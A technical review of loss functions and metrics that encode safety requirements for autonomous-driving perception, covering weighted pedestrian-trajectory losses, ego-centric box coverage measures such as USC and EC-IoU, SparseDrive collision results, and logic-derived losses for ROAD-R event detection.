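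### From detections to paths

A detector finds the pedestrians in each frame separately, and a tracker links each person's detections into a track. Avineri and colleagues give their predictor eight positions from this track, 0.2 seconds apart, and train it to output the next twelve, which cover 2.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time.

Errors in the track carry over into the prediction. If two successive positions are each 5 centimetres off in opposite directions, the pedestrian's apparent speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second. Extrapolating that speed over 2.4 seconds gives a position error of 1.2 metres. A network that uses all eight positions can average out part of this error.

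*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) tests several predictors on the output of a real tracker, using street video from Oxford. One predictor, MART, had an average error of 0.81 metres after training on clean tracks. Training it on artificially disturbed tracks, guided by a second model that was given the clean ones, reduced the error to 0.51 metres. Both figures count only the best of 20 predicted paths.

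Avineri and colleagues used much cleaner tracks, from the public inD dataset. *The inD Dataset* (2019) describes how Bock, Krajewski and colleagues filmed German road junctions from a drone, with each pixel covering about 4 centimetres of ground, and aimed for position errors below 10 centimetres. They smoothed each track using all its detections, so each position was also adjusted using detections from later moments. The eight input positions therefore contain a little information about the future, which a tracker in a moving car would not have.

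Avineri and colleagues argue that small deviations may be tolerable, whereas large ones can prevent the car from intervening in time. The data support this view, since an error of a few centimetres is within the labels' uncertainty. A buffer in the planner would also absorb small errors, but the study includes no planner.

### The loss

For each future position, the loss treats the x and y coordinates separately. If e is the difference between a predicted coordinate and its label, the loss for that coordinate is

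ℓ = e² if |e| ≤ P_t

ℓ = P_f · e² if |e| > P_t

where P_t is the threshold and P_f, a number above 1, is the penalty factor. The training loss is the average over the twelve positions and both coordinates. A program can implement the two cases with a mask, but this mask depends on the size of the error, so the program has to recalculate it at every training step.

Below the threshold P_t, this loss is ordinary squared error. Unlike a tolerance loss, it keeps pulling the prediction towards the label, which discourages a constant offset. But as with squared error, the loss value does not show whether all errors are below P_t, so an engineer has to count the violations separately.

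The Huber loss treats large errors in the opposite way, because its gradient stops growing beyond the threshold. The table gives the size of each gradient for a threshold of 1 metre, with the values for PyTorch's *HuberLoss* doubled to match squared error at small errors:

| Error in metres | Squared error | Weighted loss, P_f = 1.2 | Huber loss | Squared tolerance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
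| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

As with the lane-centre labels, the better choice depends on whether the large errors come from wrong labels. If an error is large because a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road, the label is right, and the Huber loss gives less weight to the case that matters most.

### The jump at the threshold

With P_t = 0.5 metres and P_f = 3, an error of 0.49 metres gives a loss of 0.24, and an error of 0.51 metres gives a loss of 0.78, more than three times as much. At the threshold, the loss jumps by (P_f − 1) · P_t², which is 0.5 here.

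The jump seems to give training a strong incentive to bring errors just below the threshold, but it has no such effect. Training uses only the gradient, which is 2e below the threshold and 2 · P_f · e above it, and the jump between them contributes nothing. The following loss is continuous and has the same gradients:

ℓ = e² + (P_f − 1) · max(e² − P_t², 0)

The additional penalty now applies only to the part of the squared error above P_t². This version changes the reported loss but trains a network in the same way as the original formula, except when an error is exactly at the threshold. The original loss jumps whenever an error crosses the threshold, which can mislead an engineer who uses the loss to decide when to stop training.

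The gradient of this version still jumps by a factor of P_f at the threshold. Squaring the distance beyond the threshold removes that jump too:

ℓ = e² + (P_f − 1) · max(|e| − P_t, 0)²

This is squared error plus a multiple of the squared tolerance loss. In PyTorch it takes a few lines:

```python
def path_loss(pred, label, p_t=1.0, p_f=1.2):
    e = (pred - label).abs()
    excess = torch.clamp(e - p_t, min=0)
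    return (e**2 + (p_f - 1) * excess**2).mean()
```

The smoother version adds very little for errors just above the threshold, so it needs a larger P_f to have the same effect there. For P_t = 0.5 and P_f = 3, the losses are:

| Error in metres | Original loss | Continuous, same gradients | Squared excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
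| 2.00 | 12.00 | 11.50 | 8.50 |

*Deeper Depth Prediction with Fully Convolutional Residual Networks* (Laina, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) had already used a related continuous loss, the reverse Huber loss, to estimate distances from single images. This loss is linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones. Compared with squared error, it lowered the root-mean-square error of their final network from 0.592 to 0.573, but raised an older design's from 0.746 to 0.790. They think the loss helps more through the small errors, which get a larger gradient than under squared error, so their results are weak evidence for penalising large errors more.

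### Limits of the extra weight

The threshold applies to each coordinate separately, whereas Avineri and colleagues evaluate the straight-line distance between prediction and label. With a threshold of 1 metre, a position that is 0.9 metres off in both x and y gets no extra weight, although it is 1.27 metres from its label, while one that is 1.1 metres off in x alone does. Rotating the map would therefore change which errors count as large. Applying the threshold to the distance √(eₓ² + e_y²) would avoid this.

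A heavier penalty also cannot give the network information that its input lacks. Suppose four pedestrians approach a kerb with identical tracks. Three stop there, and the fourth walks on and is 3 metres into the road after 2.4 seconds. A network that outputs one path has to predict the same position for all four. Squared error is smallest when that position is 0.75 metres into the road, which leaves an error of 2.25 metres for the fourth pedestrian. With P_t = 1 and P_f = 1.2, the values that Avineri and colleagues chose, the best prediction moves to 0.86 metres, and the fourth pedestrian's error falls only to 2.14 metres.

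With P_f = 3, the prediction would stop at exactly 1 metre, because shifting it further would also triple the weight of the three waiting pedestrians. To do much better, the network needs either inputs that distinguish the fourth pedestrian from the others or the ability to output several possible paths, as the predictors of Da Silva Martins and colleagues do.

### Data and baselines

Avineri and colleagues used recordings from one of the four junctions in inD, the Frankenburg in Aachen, which has a zebra crossing and three places where people cross informally. The recordings last 242 minutes and contain 2,099 pedestrians. The researchers randomly assigned 80 per cent of the usable pedestrian tracks to training and the rest to testing, then cut each track into overlapping samples of 20 positions.

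The 59,095 test samples come from at most about 420 tracks. Consecutive samples from a track share 19 of their 20 positions, so a hundred bad predictions may come from only a few pedestrians.

The study reports two common measures. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and recorded positions over the whole path, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last position. It also counts the samples in which either measure exceeds 1 metre.

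The best network that used positions alone was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Its ADE was 0.210 metres and its FDE 0.550 metres, compared with 0.266 and 0.703 metres for an encoder-decoder network. A simple feed-forward network had an FDE of 89.6 metres, which makes it useless as a baseline. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, predicting no movement would be only 3.4 metres off.

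A constant-velocity model, which repeats the pedestrian's last step, would be a more informative baseline. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) found that such a model approximates the movement well in most cases. Avineri and colleagues cite this work but do not test the model, so their results do not show how much the LSTM gains over simple extrapolation. The errors reported for the model in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019) are not directly comparable with theirs, because that paper predicts 4.8 seconds ahead, twice as far as they do.

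### Separating the loss from the added inputs

A second group of networks received two inputs in addition to positions. The first was the time-to-collision for up to nine vehicles, which is the time until the pedestrian and a vehicle would collide if both kept moving as they were. The second indicated which of the four crossing zones, if any, the pedestrian was in.

Feeding these values directly into the LSTM raised its ADE from 0.210 to 1.562 metres. The encoding may partly explain the increase. The program enters a very large number when no collision is expected and zero when a vehicle is missing, but a time-to-collision of zero would normally mean an immediate collision. The researchers' own design, the pooled LSTM, first compresses the time-to-collision history into two numbers and the zone history into another two.

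The study's tables together contain all four combinations of loss and network:

| Network and loss | ADE in metres | FDE in metres | Samples with ADE over 1 m | Samples with FDE over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, squared error | 0.210 | 0.550 | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, weighted loss | 0.190 | 0.503 | 161 | 6,033 |
| Pooled with added inputs, squared error | 0.205 | 0.545 | 213 | 7,271 |
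| Pooled with added inputs, weighted loss | 0.184 | 0.491 | 107 | 5,655 |

The first two rows differ only in the loss. Changing it reduced the number of samples with an ADE over 1 metre by 35 per cent and the number with an FDE over 1 metre by 20 per cent. In the pooled network, the reductions were 50 and 22 per cent. With squared error, switching to the pooled network and its added inputs reduced the same counts by 14 and 3 per cent. Most of the overall improvement therefore came with the change of loss. Avineri and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller gain from the pooled network could be due to either of the added inputs or to the network's different capacity.

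Even the best combination misses the final position by more than 1 metre in 9.6 per cent of samples. Its ADE exceeds 1 metre in only 0.18 per cent, because ADE also includes the first steps, which are easier to predict.

The number of large errors fell proportionally more than the average error, as Avineri and colleagues emphasise, but this would also happen if every error shrank by the same percentage. A uniform reduction of 9.5 per cent, the fall in ADE for the network with positions only, would bring every sample with an ADE between 1 and 1.105 metres below the limit. Many samples lie in that range, since half of those still over the limit after the change have an ADE below 1.143 metres. If the baseline's large errors similarly become rarer with size, at a roughly exponential rate, uniform shrinkage would remove 37 to 40 per cent of the ADE violations and about 15 per cent of the FDE violations.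 The measured reductions were 35 and 20 per cent, so there is little sign that the loss acted specifically on large errors.

The fall in average error is surprising, because a factor of 1.2 changes the gradients only slightly, and extra weight on large errors would normally leave the average about the same or make it slightly worse. Differences in training could explain part of the gain. The runs with squared error lasted 40 passes through the data, but the paper does not state the length of the final runs with the weighted loss. It also reports only one result per combination, with no repeats from different random starting points.

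Such differences can greatly affect the results. In a preliminary run of 20 passes, the pooled network with the weighted loss had 355 samples with an ADE over 1 metre, compared with 107 in the final run. Training each combination several times, always for the same number of passes, would show how much of the improvement is due to the loss.

### Where the threshold comes from

Avineri and colleagues tuned the threshold by training the pooled network for 20 passes with different pairs of P_t and P_f and comparing the number of samples with an ADE over 1 metre. They chose P_t = 1 metre and P_f = 1.2. They describe only a training set and a test set, so if they made this comparison on the test set, the final counts are somewhat too favourable.

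The 1-metre limit used for evaluation is also not based on a safety analysis. Avineri and colleagues call it a practical tolerance defined for the study and state that it does not separate safe predictions from unsafe ones. Deriving such a boundary would require a model of how the car responds to a wrong prediction.

The loss also does not depend on how dangerous an error is, so a 1.1-metre error gets the same weight on an empty pavement as in front of an approaching car. *FEND* (2023), an earlier path prediction method, also selects samples by difficulty, adding a loss term only for those whose loss is still high after an initial training phase. *STRAP* (2025), which predicts the paths of vehicles, instead multiplies the loss by a factor that rises with the estimated risk of the situation. Avineri and colleagues already calculate time-to-collision as an input, so they could use it to weight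 the loss similarly.

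## Boxes that must cover the object and not lie behind it

Avineri and colleagues' loss also ignores the direction of an error. A car that places a parked van one metre too close stops early, but a car that places it one metre too far away may hit it. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) turned this difference into a requirement for object detectors. The group consists of Hsuan-Cheng Liao and Hasan Esen of the car-parts maker DENSO, Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich, and Chih-Hong Cheng, who developed the lane-centre and PIXOR losses. They refined the idea in further papers up to 2026.

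### A tolerance in one direction

A predicted box must cover the whole labelled box as seen from the vehicle, and it must be no farther away. The tolerance for distance is therefore one-sided, accepting any error towards the vehicle but none away from it.

Liao and colleagues check coverage in the perspective view, the flat image that a camera would record. They project the eight corners of each three-dimensional box into this view and draw the smallest upright rectangle around them. The predicted rectangle must contain the labelled one. A large enough box could pass this check even if it were far behind the object, so they add two conditions in bird's-eye view. The nearest corner of the predicted box must be no farther away than that of the labelled box, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross.

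The requirement does not restrict the far side of the box. A car overtaking a lorry needs to know where the lorry ends, but Liao and colleagues regard this as a matter of efficiency, because the requirement applies to the hidden sides once they become visible as the car passes.

Cheng's PIXOR method needs a planner buffer large enough to cover the permitted box error. If a box meets the new requirement, the planner needs no buffer for box error on the side facing the vehicle. This helps in practice because separate companies often develop the detector and the planner and find it difficult to coordinate the buffer.

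The requirement assumes perfect labels and a prediction for every object, and it treats the vehicle as a single point. A copy of the labelled box, shrunk to half its size and placed at half the distance, looks the same from that point. If the real object is 2 metres wide and 8 metres ahead, a predicted box 1 metre wide and 4 metres ahead therefore meets the requirement. But a car 1.8 metres wide has to move 1.4 metres sideways to pass the predicted box and 1.9 metres to pass the real object.

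The requirement also applies to each frame separately. Suppose a vehicle stays 20 metres ahead, and the detector places it at 19 metres in one frame and at 20 metres half a second later. Both boxes meet the requirement, but the vehicle seems to be pulling away at 2 metres per second. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that such errors in estimated motion can lead to a collision, and leave later parts of the system to handle them.

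Finally, a detector that places every box directly in front of the car also meets the requirement, so something else has to limit errors towards the car.

### Coverage as a loss

Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) is the share of the labelled box that the predicted box covers:

IoGT = area(P ∩ G) / area(G)

where P is the predicted box, G the labelled box and P ∩ G their overlap. For three-dimensional boxes, volumes replace the areas. Liao and colleagues combine IoGT with a conventional accuracy loss:

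L = λ · (1 − IoGT) + (1 − λ) · L_acc

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the coverage term.

IoGT cannot serve as a loss on its own because an oversized box can still get a perfect score. If a predicted box of 8 by 4 metres surrounds a car that measures 4 by 2 metres from above, its IoGT is 1 because it covers the whole car. Its IoU, which also counts the excess area, is 0.25. The coverage term and its gradient are then both zero, so training on that term alone would not shrink the box. Adding the accuracy term does shrink it, but the total loss is then zero only when the prediction matches the label exactly.

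The coverage term also meets only half of the requirement, because it favours larger boxes but not nearer ones. A predicted box of the right size that lies one metre too near or one metre too far covers 3 of the car's 4 metres, so its IoGT is 0.75 either way. The loss therefore penalises a safe shift towards the sensor as heavily as a dangerous shift away from it.

λ is a poor guide to the actual balance between the two terms, because the coverage term cannot exceed 1 before weighting, while the size of the accuracy term depends on the units of the box coordinates and how wrong they are.

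Liao and colleagues tested the loss on FCOS3D, which estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image. They trained one version with a conventional loss and another with λ = 0.2, both from scratch for 20 passes through nuScenes-mini, a small subset of the nuScenes driving data. The λ = 0.2 version learned a little more slowly and its accuracy fluctuated more, but it reached a similar accuracy in the later passes. Its safety score was much higher and more stable.

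They then fine-tuned the detector for 10 passes on simulated parking scenes with pedestrians and closely parked vehicles. Accuracy again stayed similar, and the number of unsafe predictions fell.

The safety score in these trials multiplies IoGT in the perspective view by a distance ratio and by IoGT in bird's-eye view, so a loss that rewards IoGT is almost certain to raise the score. The trials show that coverage can improve without a large drop in accuracy, but the researchers point out that they do not show that a car would have fewer collisions.

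### The USC score and simulated collisions

In their 2024 paper on Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), the same group compared a revised score with collisions in a simulation. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give its definition:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT here compares the two rectangles in the perspective view. The average distance ratio (ADR) compares three corners of each box in bird's-eye view: the nearest, the leftmost visible and the rightmost visible. Each corner's ratio is its labelled distance divided by its predicted distance, capped at 1. ADR is the geometric mean of the three ratios.

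The formula in the 2026 paper takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, but according to the accompanying text it should take the smaller. As printed, it would give a full score to a box that is too far away and more than a full score to one that is too near. The distance ratio in the 2022 paper correctly uses the minimum.

If an object is 8 metres ahead in the centre of the view, a box of the right size that is one metre too near covers it completely and scores 1. The same box one metre too far away looks only 8/9 as wide and as high, so it covers 79 per cent of the labelled rectangle. Its ADR is about 0.89, which gives a USC of 0.70. USC therefore encodes the one-sided tolerance, unlike the 2022 loss. It also gives a full score to the half-size box at half the distance, which the 2022 score would have given zero because the two boxes do not overlap in bird's-eye view.

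USC applies only to objects that the detector has found. To account for missed objects and false alarms, Liao and colleagues average it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which gives half its weight to mean average precision and the other half to errors in properties such as position, size and heading. The result is NDS-USC. They then calculated how closely each measure followed the collision rate of a simulated vehicle that used the detectors:

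| Measure | Correlation with the collision rate (without sign) |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

A correlation of 0.925 means that a straight line through the scores accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in collision rates, compared with 49 per cent for a correlation of 0.699. USC alone does hardly better than NDS. The advantage appears only when the two are combined, probably because only NDS accounts for missed vehicles and only USC accounts for the direction of an error.

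The 2026 paper gives these correlations without confidence intervals. Their reliability depends on how many detectors the simulation compared and how much those detectors differed. With ten unrelated detectors, for example, the 95 per cent intervals would be wide, from about 0.12 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.699 and from 0.71 to 0.98 for one of 0.925. The correlations also come from a single simulation study by the group that designed NDS-USC, so it is unclear how well the score would predict collisions in other traffic situations or for other kinds of detector.

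An independent study supports part of the ranking. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that, across 16 detectors tested in the driving simulator CARLA, NDS predicted driving performance better than mean average precision did. Measures based on how detection errors change the planner's output did significantly worse than either. The study did not include USC, but it shows that designing a measure around driving does not necessarily make it a better predictor of driving performance.

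### EC-IoU

Once a box meets the requirement, USC stays at 1 and no longer distinguishes between a precise box and a much too large one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, therefore proposed a graded measure, the ego-centric IoU, where "ego" refers to the vehicle that carries the sensors. Each point of the labelled box gets a weight:

ω = (distance of the box's centre / distance of the point)^α

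Both distances start at the vehicle. The centre of the box always has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points less. The exponent α controls the strength of the effect, and at α = 0 all weights are 1. EC-IoU then replaces the areas inside the labelled box with weighted areas:

EC-IoU = A_ω(P ∩ G) / [A_ω(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G)]

where A_ω is the area with every point counted according to its weight. The last two terms are the part of the predicted box outside the labelled one, which has no weighting. The corresponding loss is 1 − EC-IoU.

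In a one-dimensional example with α = 2, the object extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead of the vehicle, so its centre is at 10 metres. The weight at distance x is 100/x², and the weighted length between a and b is 100 · (1/a − 1/b). The whole object has a weighted length of 4.17 metres.

If the prediction is one metre too near, from 7 to 11 metres, the overlap runs from 8 to 11 and has a weighted length of 3.41. One metre of the prediction lies outside the object, so

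EC-IoU = 3.41 / (4.17 + 1) ≈ 0.66

If the prediction is one metre too far away, from 9 to 13 metres, the overlap has a weighted length of only 2.78, and

EC-IoU = 2.78 / (4.17 + 1) ≈ 0.54

Ordinary IoU is 3/5 = 0.60 for both. A few more predictions show what the measures reward:

| Predicted box | Near side no farther than the object's | IoU | IoGT | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 m (exact) | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
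| 7 to 11 m | Yes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 9 to 13 m | No | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 8.5 to 12.5 m | No | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 6 to 10 m | Yes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 to 16 m | Yes | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

EC-IoU gives a higher score to the nearer of two equally large errors, but it still penalises safe errors. The box that is one metre too near meets the requirement but scores 0.66, which is lower than the 0.74 for the box that is half a metre too far away and breaks the requirement. Liao and colleagues prove that EC-IoU reaches 1 only when the prediction and label match exactly. Any other acceptable prediction therefore still has a loss above zero, so the loss does not encode a tolerance. No particular loss value marks the point where the requirement is met.

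The weighting also shifts uncertain predictions only modestly. For small errors in the example, each metre too far away adds about 0.62 to the loss, and each metre too near adds about 0.41. When the image leaves the distance uncertain, the prediction that minimises the average loss is still too far away in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent under ordinary IoU. With α = 4, the share falls to about 30 per cent. For the same object at 40 metres, it is about 45 per cent even with α = 4, because the near and far ends of a distant object are almost equally far from the vehicle.

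An engineer who wants an actual one-sided tolerance can use the interval distance from the label-dependent loss and end the interval at the label:

```python
near_loss = dist(near, near_lb - delta, near_lb)
```

Here `near` and `near_lb` are the distances to the nearest corners of the predicted and labelled boxes. The loss is zero if the predicted corner is at the labelled distance or up to `delta` closer. If labels can be 10 centimetres too far away, the upper end of this zero-loss interval should be 10 centimetres closer. This line covers only the distance, so the left and right edges need their own intervals.

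For real boxes, the weighted area has no simple formula. Liao and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at the corners, which adds little computation. The approximation is exact in the one-dimensional example with α = 2. In other cases it can push the score above 1. They observed this for α above 16 and corrected it by capping the score.

EC-IoU can detect errors that IoU misses when used as a metric. On nuScenes, PGD's boxes for trucks had an average IoU of 0.71 but an average EC-IoU of only 0.53, whereas its boxes for cars averaged 0.62 IoU and 0.66 EC-IoU. Liao and colleagues tested four detectors, including two that use lidar, and all four had a lower EC-IoU than IoU for trucks. They suggest that a truck's size makes it difficult to cover properly from the vehicle's angle.

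### Fine-tuning PGD and PETR

In the 2024 paper, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD on KITTI for six passes, once with an ordinary IoU loss and once with the EC-IoU loss. They measured average precision in the standard way and also with EC-IoU in place of IoU when deciding whether a box counts as correct:

| PGD on KITTI | Cars, standard | Cars, with EC-IoU | All classes, standard | All classes, with EC-IoU |
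|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.82 | 14.48 | 5.93 | 7.23 |
| IoU loss | 13.58 | 17.95 | 7.21 | 9.36 |
| EC-IoU loss | 14.63 | 18.45 | 7.42 | 10.07 |

Most of the improvement came from the IoU loss alone, and weighting towards the vehicle added the rest. The IoU loss accounts for 3.47 of the 3.97 points gained for cars under the EC-IoU measure, and for three quarters of the gain across all classes. These are the best results of ten runs, so the half-point difference between the two losses for cars could be due to chance. For pedestrians, the EC-IoU score fell from 5.59 to 5.26 after fine-tuning with the EC-IoU loss. Liao and colleagues suspect that the dataset contains too few pedestrians, especially at close range.

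The 2026 paper repeats the test on nuScenes with PGD and PETR, another camera-based detector. Liao and colleagues trained both for 12 passes and then for another six with either the original loss or EC-IoU, so both versions had the same amount of training. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Detector and loss | EC-IoU (α = 2) | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original loss | 0.397 | 64.19 |
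| PGD, EC-IoU with α = 2 | 0.408 | 65.28 |
| PGD, EC-IoU with α = 4 | 0.405 | 65.36 |
| PETR, original loss | 0.360 | 64.10 |
| PETR, EC-IoU with α = 2 | 0.363 | 64.68 |
| PETR, EC-IoU with α = 4 | 0.365 | 64.79 |

The improvements are small but all in the same direction. Conventional accuracy rose too. For example, PGD's mean average precision went from 46.86 to 47.62 with α = 4, so it is unlikely that the detectors just shifted every box towards the vehicle at the expense of precision. However, the 2026 test did not include an ordinary IoU loss. Given the KITTI result, that comparison is needed to tell whether the gain came from the weighting or from using an overlap loss at all.

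### Detectors that use roadside sensors

Liao and colleagues also used EC-IoU to evaluate detectors that combine a vehicle's sensors with cameras and lidar mounted at an intersection. The intersection sensors see behind obstacles, but they view objects from a different side than the vehicle does.

With lidar alone, the roadside sensors raised mean average precision from 56.98 to 67.49 for objects visible from the vehicle. When EC-IoU was used to judge which boxes were correct, the roadside sensors raised it only from 55.09 to 55.76. Many of the additional boxes counted as correct without EC-IoU apparently lay slightly too far from the vehicle. With cameras and lidar together, the advantage remained, at 68.44 with the roadside sensors and 60.94 without them.

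Liao and colleagues estimate from this last difference of 7.5 points that roadside sensors could reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. The estimate is poorly supported because the calculation multiplies the gain by an assumed correlation and by the random variation in a yearly count that averages 5.48. That variation would exist even if perception never changed, so it doesn't show how many collisions better perception would prevent. The researchers say the estimate relies on strong assumptions.

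### SparseDrive

The most direct evidence on collisions comes from SparseDrive, a network that takes camera images and produces a planned path for the car. It detects objects, maps the road and forecasts how other road users will move, and one combined loss trains all these parts together. Liao and colleagues added the EC-IoU loss to the part for detection, left the rest unchanged and trained each version ten times. The averages were:

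| SparseDrive version | NDS | IoU (%) | EC-IoU (%) | Collision rate (%) | Distance from the human driver's path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 52.43 | 43.97 | 42.46 | 0.111 | 0.59 |
| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 43.67 | 43.15 | 0.086 | 0.60 |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 43.51 | 43.25 | 0.078 | 0.60 |

With α = 4, SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 30 per cent. Its detection score fell by about one point, so unlike PGD and PETR, it became slightly less accurate by conventional measures.

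One step in the planner could explain why less accurate detection leads to fewer collisions. The network proposes several paths and rejects those that would hit another road user at its predicted position (*SparseDrive*, 2024). This step alone reduced the original network's collision rate from 0.12 to 0.08 per cent. Boxes closer to the car would rule out more of the risky paths. Liao and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the modified network brakes earlier in one example where another vehicle cuts in.

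The collision rate comes from an open-loop test, in which the network never drives. *InsightDrive* (2025) describes the usual procedure on nuScenes, which compares each planned path with the recorded one and checks whether the planned path would collide with other road users. Those road users move as recorded whatever the network plans, and an error in one plan does not affect the situation in which the network makes the next.

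The number of plans with a collision is also very small. The validation data contain 150 scenes of 20 seconds, labelled twice a second, which gives about 6,000 plans. A rate of 0.111 per cent corresponds to between six and seven plans, and 0.078 per cent to between four and five. Successive plans within a scene are half a second apart, so one or two traffic situations could account for the entire difference. Averaging over ten runs reduces the influence of chance in training, but all ten runs were evaluated on the same 150 scenes.

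Liao and colleagues do not report how much the ten runs varied. Both exponents lowered the collision rate, and the stronger weighting lowered it more, which is evidence for a real effect. However, *SparseDrive* gives a collision rate of 0.08 per cent and an NDS of 52.5 for the original small network, so the modified network only matches the collision rate first published for the unmodified one. As with PGD and PETR, there is no version with an ordinary IoU loss for comparison.

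The same network's results are very different in a closed-loop test, in which the car follows the network's plan and its next observations depend on the result. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) used NeuroNCAP, a benchmark that turns nuScenes recordings into realistic simulations and puts the car on a collision course. SparseDrive collided in 52.7 per cent of these cases, and in 28.2 per cent after fine-tuning on artificially generated near-collisions. The same training clearly improved another network, UniAD, in open-loop tests, but only modestly in closed-loop tests.

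Theocharous and colleagues did not test EC-IoU, so the reduction from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent has been shown only in an open-loop test by the group that designed the loss. An independent check could use the Theocharous benchmark to compare how often SparseDrive avoids the collision when trained with the original loss, with an added IoU loss and with an added EC-IoU loss, repeating the training several times for each.

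## Logical requirements for road-event detection

Researchers wrote most of the losses so far by translating requirements from words into formulas by hand. This step can introduce mistakes, such as the one in the distance formula printed in Cheng's 2020 paper. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) instead uses fixed rules to turn a requirement written in logic into a loss. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method and 243 logical requirements to train detectors on driving videos. One requirement is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once.

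### From a formula to a loss

DL2 has four basic rules. L(A) is the loss for requirement A, and c is a positive constant:

| Requirement | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | c if a equals b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

All other formulas can be rewritten into forms that these rules cover. For example, a = b becomes "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", which gives the loss |a − b|. A "not" moves inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B".

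Losses are never negative, so a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, while a product is zero if at least one of them is. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the requirement holds, which Fischer and colleagues state as a theorem for every formula in the language.

A tolerance is the requirement that y − Δ ≤ ŷ and ŷ ≤ y + Δ. The rules give

L = max(y − Δ − ŷ, 0) + max(ŷ − y − Δ, 0)

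At most one of the two terms can be positive, so the loss equals max(|ŷ − y| − Δ, 0). Cheng uses the square of this tolerance loss for lane centres.

The mask follows from the rule for "or". DL2 has no separate rule for "if A, then B" and reads it as "not A or B", as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains. "If the label is 1, then X" becomes "lb ≠ 1 or X". The first part has a loss of c when the label is 1 and 0 when it is not. For labels of 0 or 1, and with c = 1, the product is

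lb · L(X)

Adding "and if the label is 0, then Y" gives lb · L(X) + (1 − lb) · L(Y), the formula that the PyTorch and TensorFlow programs use. Fischer and colleagues found that the value of c had no significant influence in their experiments, but here c multiplies the whole loss for X and so sets the weight of the rule.

### The requirements in ROAD-R

ROAD-R consists of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long. Every labelled box has labels for the agent, its actions and its location, such as "pedestrian", "waiting to cross" and "left pavement". There are 41 labels in all.

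Each requirement is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. The traffic-light requirement becomes "not red or not green", and 214 of the 243 requirements similarly prevent two labels from applying together. Two others require that every box has an agent and that every agent except a traffic light has a location. The rest mostly link actions to agents. Together, the requirements allow 4,985,868 of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or about one in 441,000.

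Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote the requirements by hand and kept only those that every label in the dataset satisfied. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some labels violated it due to labelling errors. They also left out rules that people can break, such as the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings.

Checking a requirement against the labels cannot show that it holds on real roads. One of the 243 requirements states that a cyclist cannot brake. Another states that a traffic light cannot be red and amber at once, although British lights show both together before turning green. The requirements also concern consistency, which is only part of safety, so a detector that reports a red light as green violates none of them.

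Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six leading video detectors, which differed in how they combined information across frames. At a class threshold of 0.1, more than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one requirement, and at 0.9 this rose to 99 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the six detectors labelled at least one traffic light as both red and green. One of the more accurate detectors broke more requirements than the least accurate one, so greater accuracy did not mean fewer violations.

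The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how often the detectors predict contradictory labels. A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two requirements, because it lacks both an agent label and a location label. Most predictions broke about two, and violations became more common at high thresholds, where fewer labels qualify. Both patterns suggest that missing labels caused many of the violations. For a planner, a box without an agent label is a different problem from a traffic light with two colours, so an engineer should count missing and contradictory labels separately.

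### Fuzzy-logic losses

To train on the requirements, Giunchiglia and colleagues used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. A label's predicted probability serves as its degree of truth, and "not a" has the value 1 − a. They tried three standard versions of "or":

- Gödel: max(a, b)
- Łukasiewicz: min(a + b, 1)
- product: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

They then added a penalty to the ordinary detection loss:

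L = α · Σᵢ (1 − tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the degree of truth of requirement i, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

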